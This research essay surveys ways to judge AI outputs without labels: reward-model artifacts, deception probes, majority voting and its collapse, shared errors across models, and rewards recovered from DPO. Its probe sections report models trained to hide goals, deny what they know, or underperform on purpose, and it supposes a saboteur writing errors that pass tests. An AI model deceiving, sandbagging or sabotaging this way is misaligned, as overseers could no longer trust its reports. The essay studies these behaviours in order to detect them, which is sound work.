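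In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored existing text with a reward model and trained a language model to predict the text given its score. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains that they put a marker for "good" before each sentence or line that scored above a threshold, and a marker for "bad" before the others. To generate new text, they supplied the "good" marker and let the model continue. The text determines the marker in the training documents, but this direction reverses at generation. Because the "good" marker stands for what the reward model scored highly, an aim set this way reproduces the noisy label, including its errors. If the reward model wrongly favored long sentences, for example, the "good" marker would cause the language model to write long sentences.

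### Decoding the user's intention

A reward model from April 2026 infers an intention from a finished answer, but the intention belongs to the user. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, assume that two things produce an answer: what the user wants, which the prompt expresses, and artifacts such as padding or flattery that have nothing to do with the prompt. They trained a decoder to take a numerical representation of an answer and reconstruct that of the prompt. Each of 20,000 prompts came with four answers from different sources, so that whatever the answers shared was likely to reflect the request and their quirks would tend to cancel out. The squared error of the reconstruction, s(Q, X), measures how far an answer has strayed from the request, and training with it in effect changes the reward to

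r(Q, X) − k · s(Q, X),

where k sets the size of the penalty.

The decoder was good at spotting artifacts. It picked an answer that people had preferred over a longer or more flattering rewrite of it 87.7% of the time, but over an answer that people had rejected only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Adding the penalty nevertheless raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%. It slightly lowered accuracy on safety, from 89.73% to 88.24%, since a good reply to a harmful request often refuses to do what the user wants.

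*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses a language model to write the instruction that would most plausibly have produced a given response.

Lu and colleagues trained their decoder on answers that nobody had judged, and this improved a reward model. But the answers were paired with their prompts, and the decoder learned relevance from them. The user's intention affects the answer through Q, which is already an input to the causal view's f(Q, X). The result therefore doesn't show that the policy's own aim matters to quality, and the decoder's failure on rejected answers suggests that most of what people care about is something other than relevance.

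### Looking for deceptive intent inside the model

If two aims can produce the same text, a judge needs evidence from outside the text to tell them apart. A language model computes each word through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which might contain evidence of the aim. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from these activations.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how an influential probe developed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) works. Goldowsky-Dill's team gave a model the same factual statement under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. They trained the probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They left out the activations for the end of each statement, so the training data covered "The blue whale is the" but not the words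 that make the claim true or false. Since the statements were identical under both instructions, the probe could succeed only by detecting the effect of the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold for flagging a response, and correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. If deception is rare, most of the responses the probe flags would be honest. Among 100,000 responses of which 100 are deceptive, it would catch about 73 and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones.

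Natarajan and colleagues tested this kind of probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses from the model Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one (0.5 is chance). The average was 0.689, but the probe scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374, worse than chance, on one set of lies told under pressure. The wording of the two training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation between probes. Using instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score on that set of lies from 0.374 to 0.697. The researchers chose the best probe for each set after seeing the results, so the improvement is an upper limit, but it suggests that "deceptive" covers several aims that look different inside the model.

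Cooney and colleagues studied models that they had trained to hide something. One treats the user as a woman and uses feminine endings when translating her words into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. Three detectors based on activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested. Their median accuracy fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the hidden reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning.

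The most recent results are much stronger. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and came close to running the author-swap test in a laboratory. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it, so the same denial was a lie from one model and honest from the other. With the reasoning removed, a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 99.5%.

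Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five, 81% and 83% for two with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 63% for one that underperformed at mathematics. The last figure rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the underperformance, so the model may not have been representing its goal without the example. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial, did about as well overall, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%.

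Some probes get their information from the output rather than from the internal state of the model that produced it. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model's activations. Gemini's aims could have affected those activations only through the record, so the probe was in effect judging the finished output. Its AUROC for falsified information was 0.979, which shows that falsification can leave traces in the output. But the probe caught 56.8% of cases at a false alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%, so a probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the thresholds that matter in practice.

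### When there may be no aim to find

All these figures depend on somebody knowing which outputs were deceptive. Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers have enough reliable examples. They contrast a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. The owner believes that the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may just have learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. If it isn't, the prompt triggers the output directly, and there is no intention I between them for a judge to infer.

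Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model intends to deceive. When a test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, it lied to the "President", but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would, so it may not have intended to mislead anyone. Prompts can change what a model believes, too. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was hard to talk out of the claim, and Smith and colleagues think it may have been sincere.

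They suggest varying the situation, for example by changing what the audience believes, to see whether the behavior adapts as a real strategy would. A judge who has only one finished output can't run this experiment on the policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, so their approach concerns the model's knowledge more than its aims.

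Even then, it can be unclear whose belief is at issue. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the persona free users meet may, in a sense, believe it has no hidden goal. If so, the aim belongs to a persona that the prompt selects, and the question of what "the policy" intends may have no single answer.

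### The chain from intention to quality

Someone who holds the causal view can accept all this for labels that name aims and still deny that it matters for "correct". For labels about content, the reply goes, the graph is a chain:

I → X → Y.

The aim affects correctness only by affecting what the author writes. In symbols,

P(Y | Q, X, I) = P(Y | Q, X),

so once a judge has fully assessed the output, learning the aim adds nothing.

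Real judges often can't assess the whole output, and then the aim can matter a great deal. Suppose that a judge can't follow a long program at all, but knows that 90% of the policy's programs come from an honest aim and 10% from a deceptive one. Honest programs are correct 80% of the time and deceptive ones 10% of the time. The chance that a given program is correct is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%.

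The judge should lower this to 10% after learning that the aim was deceptive. A probe gives less certain information. If it catches 73.2% of deceptive cases with a 1% false alarm rate, and its alarms depend only on the aim, the chance falls to about 18% after an alarm and rises to about 78% if there is none.

Knowing the aim helps less as the judge's own checks improve. Suppose every correct program passes a set of tests, but some incorrect ones pass too. For a program that passes, the chances of being correct are as follows.

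| Share of incorrect programs that pass | Correct, if the aim was honest | Correct, if the aim was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the tests are useless) | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 10% | 98% | 53% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 0% (the tests are perfect) | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column is based on the optimistic assumption that deceptive errors are no more likely than honest ones to pass the tests. A saboteur who knows the tests will choose errors that pass them, so a judge may need very thorough checks before the aim stops mattering.

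The chain also weakens the causal view's case against using unlabelled outputs, even though the chain's last arrow runs from the output to the label. That case requires the policy's distribution of outputs to carry no information about the standard f. But an author who wants a program to fail must use f, or a belief about it, to decide what to write. If a saboteur always breaks programs by mishandling empty lists, a large unlabelled sample may contain a cluster of programs with that fault. The cluster's edge would then separate correct programs from incorrect ones, because the saboteur chose the fault for its effect on correctness. A few careful checks would show which cluster was bad, and the company could correct a weak judge's verdicts throughout it. Varied or well-disguised sabotage would leave no such cluster.

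## The knowledge view: the output carries traces of what the model knew

The knowledge view starts from the link between what is true and what a policy tends to write. A model that has learned to multiply usually gives the correct answer, 408, when asked for 17 × 24. Honest outputs like this can carry information about the standard. Sabotaged programs can carry it too, because a saboteur has to know what makes a program fail.

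### The true answer as a common cause

On this view, the true answer T affects the label by two routes:

T → what the model learned → X → Y, and T → Y.

If a(X) is an output's final answer, then Y is "correct" when a(X) = T and "incorrect" otherwise. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia, so people wrote that in encyclopedias and news reports, and a model trained on those texts tends to answer "Canberra". The same fact makes that answer correct. The value of 17 × 24 is less natural to call a cause, because nobody could change it, but the model still learned from worked sums that people mostly got right.

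Y is still a function of the output and the facts, as on the causal view. Changing "Canberra" to "Sydney" makes the answer incorrect, whoever wrote it. The author-swap test doesn't detect the common cause here, because swapping the author leaves the prompt, and therefore T, unchanged. Changing T does detect it. If Australia had moved its capital to Sydney decades ago, models would usually answer "Sydney", and that answer would be correct.

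The argument that unlabelled outputs are useless needed θ, which describes the policy's distribution over outputs, to be unrelated to φ, the rule that links outputs to labels. Now φ contains T, and θ depends on T through training. What a learner should believe about the true answer after studying the policy is

P(T = t | θ) ∝ P(T = t) · P(θ | T = t),

so unlabelled outputs are evidence about the label because they are evidence about θ.

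Drawing more samples shows more precisely how often a model's answers agree, but gives no further evidence about whether the shared answer is right. Suppose that when 60% of a model's answers to a question agree, the shared answer is right 80% of the time. A hundred samples would show that roughly 60% agree, and a million would show it almost exactly, but the probability that the answer is right would stay at 80%. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) describes the samples as depending on an unobserved variable that they all share, and proves that voting then gives a biased estimate of how good the outputs are.

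### Voting over samples

The simplest way to use the link is majority voting. A program draws N outputs for the same prompt, extracts the final answer from each and picks the most common one. It can then label each output "correct" if its answer matches the most common one and "incorrect" otherwise. These labels Ỹ are noisy, but no judge is required to produce them.

Voting requires answers that software can compare. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* that voting does not work for tasks such as coding, where two correct programs may look different. The company with 100,000 programs could run all the programs for one task on the same inputs and vote on the results, but this would check the programs only on those inputs. When the question is whether an output is "helpful", there may be no single T to vote on.

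Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove what happens as the number of samples grows. Let p₁ be the probability that the policy gives the correct answer, and let p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities of the wrong answers. If the correct answer is more probable than each wrong one, then

P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²), summed over the wrong answers k.

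The sum shrinks to zero as N grows, so the vote becomes certain to be right. If some wrong answer k is more probable than the correct one, then

P(the vote is right) ≤ exp(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²),

and the vote becomes certain to be wrong.

The correct answer doesn't need an absolute majority to win the vote. Suppose a policy gives it 45% of the time and gives two wrong answers 30% and 25% of the time. With 100 samples, the theorem guarantees that the vote is right with probability at least 73%, and the actual probability is about 96%. Now suppose the policy has learned a common misconception, which it gives 50% of the time, while it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time.

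| Number of samples | Vote is right: 45% correct, 30% and 25% wrong | Vote is right: 30% correct, 50% and 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 28% |
| 5 | 53% | 26% |
| 100 | about 96% | about 1% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | under 0.001% |

(In the table, ties are broken at random.) More sampling helps in the first case and hurts in the second, and the samples alone don't show which case applies. Three answers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would look the same whether the first or the second was correct. Voting therefore relies on the assumption that the policy's most probable answer is the true one. This assumption plays the same role as "kind reveals quality" did for the 100 answers of varying length.

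### Scatter and confidence

The spread of the answers can at least suggest when to distrust a vote. Farquhar and colleagues introduced a well-known measure of it, semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. Their method draws several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers that split nine to one have an entropy of 0.33, and ten that split four, three and three have an entropy of 1.09. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

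Entropy does not separate the two cases above. It is 1.07 for the policy that is right 45% of the time and 1.03 for the one with the misconception. If the second policy gave the misconception 95% of the time, the entropy would be lower still and the wrong answer would look reliable. Farquhar and colleagues aimed their method at arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, rather than at errors a model has learned and makes consistently.

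A model's internal activity may contain more information than its answers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Damani and others (2025) trained small probes on a model's hidden representations to predict whether using more computation on a question would improve the response. This suggests that the activations reflect how well the model is likely to do on a question, which is different from showing whether a particular answer is correct.

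Du and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty from its word probabilities and observed that correct answers that were not the most common often had low uncertainty. They therefore gave confident answers more weight and added a bonus for answers that were both rare and confident. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 44.2 on five benchmarks when trained with these weights, compared with 41.5 when trained with plain votes. They also discarded very rare answers, so confidence may not account for the whole gain.

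Confidence can also be a worse guide than how often the model gives an answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared ways of labelling the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Labels based on the most common answer were wrong for 7.5% of responses, while labels based on the answer with the highest total confidence were wrong for 23.3%. A more basic limit is that even a perfect lie-detecting probe like Hollinsworth and colleagues' would not detect a misconception the model sincerely holds.

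### Training on the votes

Developers can also use the votes to train the model that produced them. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. The model wrote 64 responses to each question. Responses that agreed with the most common answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. The researchers trained the model on the benchmark questions themselves, but without the correct answers.

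On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-response accuracy from 46.7% to 83.4%. Wilson and colleagues cite the corresponding figures for a vote of 64 responses, which rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only made the model consistently give the answer it originally gave most often, its single-response accuracy would have ended near 66.4%. It ended well above that, so on many questions the model's most common answer must have changed from wrong to right.

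Part of Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong vote still gives most responses the right reward. Suppose all ten responses to a question are wrong, and the most common answer appears twice. The vote wrongly rewards two responses but correctly gives nothing to the other eight, so 80% of the rewards are right. On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics benchmark, the voted answer was initially right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. The 92% figure makes the votes look better than they are. In the example, giving every response a reward of 0 would be right all ten times, but the model would learn nothing from it. The vote's rewards are right only eight times, and they train the model to repeat a wrong answer.

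The gains were smaller where the model knew less. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, and its accuracy rose by 45.4 percentage points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that training on votes can also collapse. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on problems it had not seen. On two of their three training sets, training on votes worked about as well as training on true labels. On the third and hardest, DAPO, performance at first rose as fast as with true labels, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing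 nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the highest possible reward because the answers all agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of the same failure. After 846 steps on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave the final answer 0 to two unrelated questions, although its reasoning had reached the correct answer to both. In one, it had calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar. T still influenced the reasoning but no longer influenced the final answer, which is the only part of the output that a vote counts. A judge that read the whole output could have recovered the right answer.

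Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. Someone with a few true labels can stop training when performance peaks, and labels for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find that point. Taking the votes from the original model, instead of updating them during training, kept performance stable. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also worked, even when the researchers chose them without labels, by how strongly the original model's responses agreed.

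Even without a general collapse, a model can get stuck on wrong answers to individual questions. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained models to answer ten-option multiple-choice questions by choosing a letter without written reasoning. When two answers start with similar probabilities, chance in the first few rounds of sampling often decides which one leads, and the votes then keep reinforcing it. In one set of experiments, the researchers continued training for 300 steps, and the leading answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 questions where it had reached a probability of at least 95%. They also summarise work by Lin and others (2026), who found that a wrong majority is almost irreversible once the correct answer has been in the minority for long enough.

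### How wrong votes can give the right update

The voting theorem would lead us to expect both lock-in and collapse, but it cannot explain how training on votes turns wrong majorities into right ones. Wilson and colleagues looked for the explanation in how models learn from many questions at once. Each training step adds up the changes for every question in a batch and applies the total to the parameters the questions share. The researchers asked whether votes and true labels would change those parameters in the same direction.

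They tested five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each response, they calculated the parameter change that would make it more likely. They then combined these changes twice, once with votes as the reward and once with true labels, and compared the two totals by their cosine, which is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

A cosine of 1 would be too much to expect, since even two updates based on true labels differ if they come from different questions. Splitting the questions into halves, the researchers found that such updates had cosines of 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. Updates from votes on one half agreed with true-label updates on the other half almost as well. To remove the effect of sampling particular questions, they calculated

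c = X/√(Y·Z),

where, only in this formula, X is the cosine between vote and true-label updates, Y between two true-label updates and Z between two vote updates, each taken across the halves. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base this is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. The corrected cosine was indistinguishable from 1 for every model, so with enough questions the votes would push the parameters in the same direction as true labels.

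One reason is that a question's own reward has little effect on how the model answers it. In a batch of 64 or 128 questions, that reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on the question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions that had both right and wrong responses. The update from majority votes still made correct responses more likely on 82% of these questions, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong vote.

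The other reason is that the errors mostly cancel. If 100 changes of equal size point in unrelated directions, their total is only about 10 times as large as one of them, whereas 100 changes in the same direction add up to 100 times as much. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong vote and B the number of questions in a batch. Let ρₑ be the average cosine between the errors on different questions, and ρ₉ the average cosine between their true-label updates. If the errors and updates on single questions are of similar size, Wilson and colleagues' formula for the size R of the total error relative to the true-label update becomes

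R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ₉).

This counts only the part of the error that changes the update's direction. Suppose 30% of votes are wrong and ρ₉ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), R is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.02 with 25,600. But if ρₑ is 0.08, R is about 0.6 in both cases, and more data will not reduce it. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers measured an average cosine of about 0.02 between true-label updates on questions where the majority was right. The errors in the votes were 30 to 60 times less aligned than those updates, about as little as if the rewards had been random.

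They then tested the explanation by flipping some of the true labels, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct responses incorrect and the shortest incorrect responses correct. Both versions flipped about the same share of labels. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true-label update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base (values above 1 are due to sampling error).

| Approximate share of labels flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by a shared rule |
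|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips at a rate of 30% shrink the expected update to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its size without changing its direction. At the same rate, the shared rule turns the update slightly away from the right direction. Errors that share a pattern therefore do far more damage than frequent random errors. A judge that wrongly rejects long answers, as in world A, makes errors of this kind and could mislead training more than a judge that is wrong twice as often but at random.

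Training on votes corrected some wrong majorities. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. The researchers did not deliberately train on any of the 134. After 20 steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66, almost three times as many as would be expected by chance from drawing new samples. Of the 68 problems that started with a correct majority, three switched to a wrong one.

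True labels still did better over a whole training run. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-response vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of training with votes, and to 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the number of questions in each batch did not close the gap. The errors in successive updates shared a small component in the same direction, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but Wilson and colleagues do not claim that this explains the whole difference. Their full training runs were short and used only one model.

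How often to refresh the votes is unclear. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses using the original model's votes, which were nearly as accurate as the current model's (right on 33% of questions, compared with 35%). The older votes produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for current ones. But Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed votes kept training stable. The model may therefore learn more per step from current votes, but using them may also allow it to drift towards answers that are easy to agree on.

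Cancelling errors is of limited use for correcting a judge. It makes the sum of many labels reliable without showing which labels are wrong, so it would not directly correct the verdict on any particular output. But the trained model can answer the same questions again, and its new answers can be put to a vote. On MATH-500, this raised the share of correct votes from 66.4% to 85.2% without any true labels, which contradicts the claim that unlabelled outputs can never help to predict correctness. The model had already acquired the information about T by learning from human-written text.

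### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If one model's favourite answer may be a misconception, asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies.

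*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Mistakes became more alike as capability rose when the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers and adjusted for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

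More recent studies suggest the problem has persisted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

A standard formula shows how little extra opinions can add. If the errors of N judges have an average correlation r, they provide about as much information as

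N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studied rough numerical estimates, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two samples from the same model and 0.59 between samples from different models. By the same formula, any number of samples from one model is worth at most 1.1 independent estimates, and asking many different models raises this only to 1.7.

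Average correlations can also hide how often every model fails on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of the questions in one set. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11%. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the shared failures. But where the models do share an error, adding another similar model to the vote would probably add another wrong answer.

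Wilson and colleagues measured errors across questions, which differ from errors that different models share on one question. If all models believed one particular myth, this would hardly affect the direction of a training update based on thousands of unrelated questions, but nobody could correct a judge's verdict on that question by comparing it with the policy's votes. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models because they approve wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

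Suppose the votes and a cheap judge each mislabel 20% of outputs. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 32% of outputs, and experts who check only those will find four-fifths of the judge's mistakes. If the votes and the judge make the same errors, they will never disagree, and the experts will find none of the mistakes.

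## The training view: outputs are shaped by earlier judgments

A policy and a judge can also share errors because developers trained the policy on the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of outputs, and its scores then serve as the policy's reward.

The training view holds that this history undermines the causal view's case against unlabelled outputs. Schölkopf and colleagues considered the independence of cause and mechanism plausible for a mechanism of nature that "does not care what we feed into it". The cell's splicing machinery, for example, works in much the same way whatever genes it receives. But training adapts a policy to its judge, so the cause is fitted to the mechanism and the learner's prior should not factorise. The judge's standard affects the verdict by two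 routes:

judge's standard → policy → X → Ỹ, and judge's standard → Ỹ.

The judge's standard is therefore a common cause of the output and the noisy label. On the knowledge view, the true answer T plays a similar role for the output and the clean label.

### Reading the judge's scores from the policy

Fix a prompt. Let π0(x) be the probability that the starting policy writes output x, π(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the reward. Maximising the reward alone would push the policy towards writing only the top-scoring outputs, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training then tries to maximise

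Σ π(x) · r(x) − β Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/π0(x)), with both sums over all outputs x.

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain how to find the best policy. Define

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

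where Z is the sum of π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(x) and substituting the result into the quantity to be maximised gives

β log Z − β Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/π*(x)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is the divergence between π and π*, which is smallest when the two are equal, so π* is the best policy. The same equation also works in reverse. Anyone who knows the policy before and after training can calculate

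r(x) = β log(π(x)/π0(x)) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant, β log Z, cancels when we compare two outputs for the same prompt. Rafailov's team also proved that, if the starting policy gives every output a nonzero probability, exactly one policy corresponds to each set of reward differences. The log-ratio therefore preserves all the information about the reward that we could get by comparing outputs.

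Here is an example with three possible outputs and β = 1.

| Output | π0(x) | Judge's reward r(x) | π0(x) · exp(r(x)) | π(x) | log(π(x)/π0(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 3.776, and dividing its entries by Z gives the trained policy. In the last column, B is 1 above A and A is 1 above C, the same differences as between the judge's rewards. Adding log Z = 1.329 to each entry in that column gives the rewards.

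Working out what the judge rewarded requires the starting policy, or a sample of its outputs, as well as outputs from the trained policy. If the starting policy had been (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the trained policy would produce A about three times as often as B, even though the judge prefers B. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a common shortcut when the starting policy is unavailable, which is to set its probability to 1 for every output. The score then depends only on the trained policy's probabilities, and in this example it would wrongly rank A first.

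The formula is exact only if training reaches the best policy and the policy can take any form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the equivalence between rewards and policies holds when the policy can set every output's probability separately. A real language model can't do this, so it can represent only some possible rewards.

### The judge's errors come back too

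Suppose the true quality of outputs A, B and C is 2, 1 and 0. The log-ratios still rank B first, because true quality played no part in the training. They recover the judge's ranking, which correctly places C last but wrongly places B above A.

Such an error can cancel the benefit of training or do worse. The next table applies the same formula with two strengths of penalty.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward from the judge | Average true quality |
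|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| After training, β = 1 | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.808 | 0.010 | 1.80 | 1.17 |

With β = 1, avoiding C improves the policy's outputs, but replacing A with B worsens them almost as much. Halving the penalty further raises the average reward the judge gives but leaves the outputs worse than they were before training.

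The same limit applies to the 100 answers of varying length. If a company trained its policy on the verdicts of the judge that rejects long answers, the policy would write fewer long answers. The drop would be the same in world A, where the long answers are good, and in world B, where they are bad. Comparing the policy's outputs before and after training would therefore show that the judge penalises length, but not whether it should.

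On the training view, the distribution of outputs gives information about the noisy label, and about the clean label only as far as the judge was right. If the reward comes from a complete set of tests that defines "correct", the two labels are the same and the log-ratios are evidence about the clean one. The log-ratios could also help if the judge that trained the policy was better than the one now in use. For example, log-ratios from a policy trained on experts' comparisons could be used to check a cheap model's verdicts. But if the policy was trained on the cheap model's own verdicts, its log-ratios would only reflect those same verdicts.

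### How well the recovered reward works

Rafailov's team used the formula to train policies directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), substitutes the log-ratio for the reward and adjusts the policy to make the preferred output in each pair score higher. The trained policy is also an implicit reward model, since its log-ratios can rank new outputs.

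Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Explicit reward models calculate a score from the language model's internal representation of the whole answer. The team trained both kinds from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), using the same comparisons and objective. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better answer first (50% is chance).

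| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
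| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Compared with the explicit models, the implicit models did worst when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. To isolate this problem, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model learned this perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, which is so far below chance that they had nearly reversed the ranking.

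An explicit reward model scores a representation that largely reflects meaning, so raising the score of one answer also tends to raise the scores of answers that mean the same thing. An implicit reward model's score depends on the probability of the exact words. If training makes "yes" more probable at some point in an answer, it takes probability away from other words that could appear there, including "sure", so the reward for a paraphrase of a good answer can fall.

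Razin's team also tested the idea that implicit models are poor judges because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle in which a correct answer is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit model scored a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model did. Yet it never wrote a correct route itself. With β = 1, an output's probability only has to grow about 2.7 times relative to a competing output's to give it a reward advantage of 1, so an output that started at one in a billion can still be very unlikely. Unlabelled outputs from this model would contain no correct routes to learn from, even though its probabilities could be used to identify them.

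These results concern models trained directly on comparisons. Reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model might spread the reward more evenly over paraphrases, because the reward model scores them more consistently. But the experiments show that the exact formula doesn't guarantee a good judge, even apart from errors in the training verdicts.

### Approval without correctness

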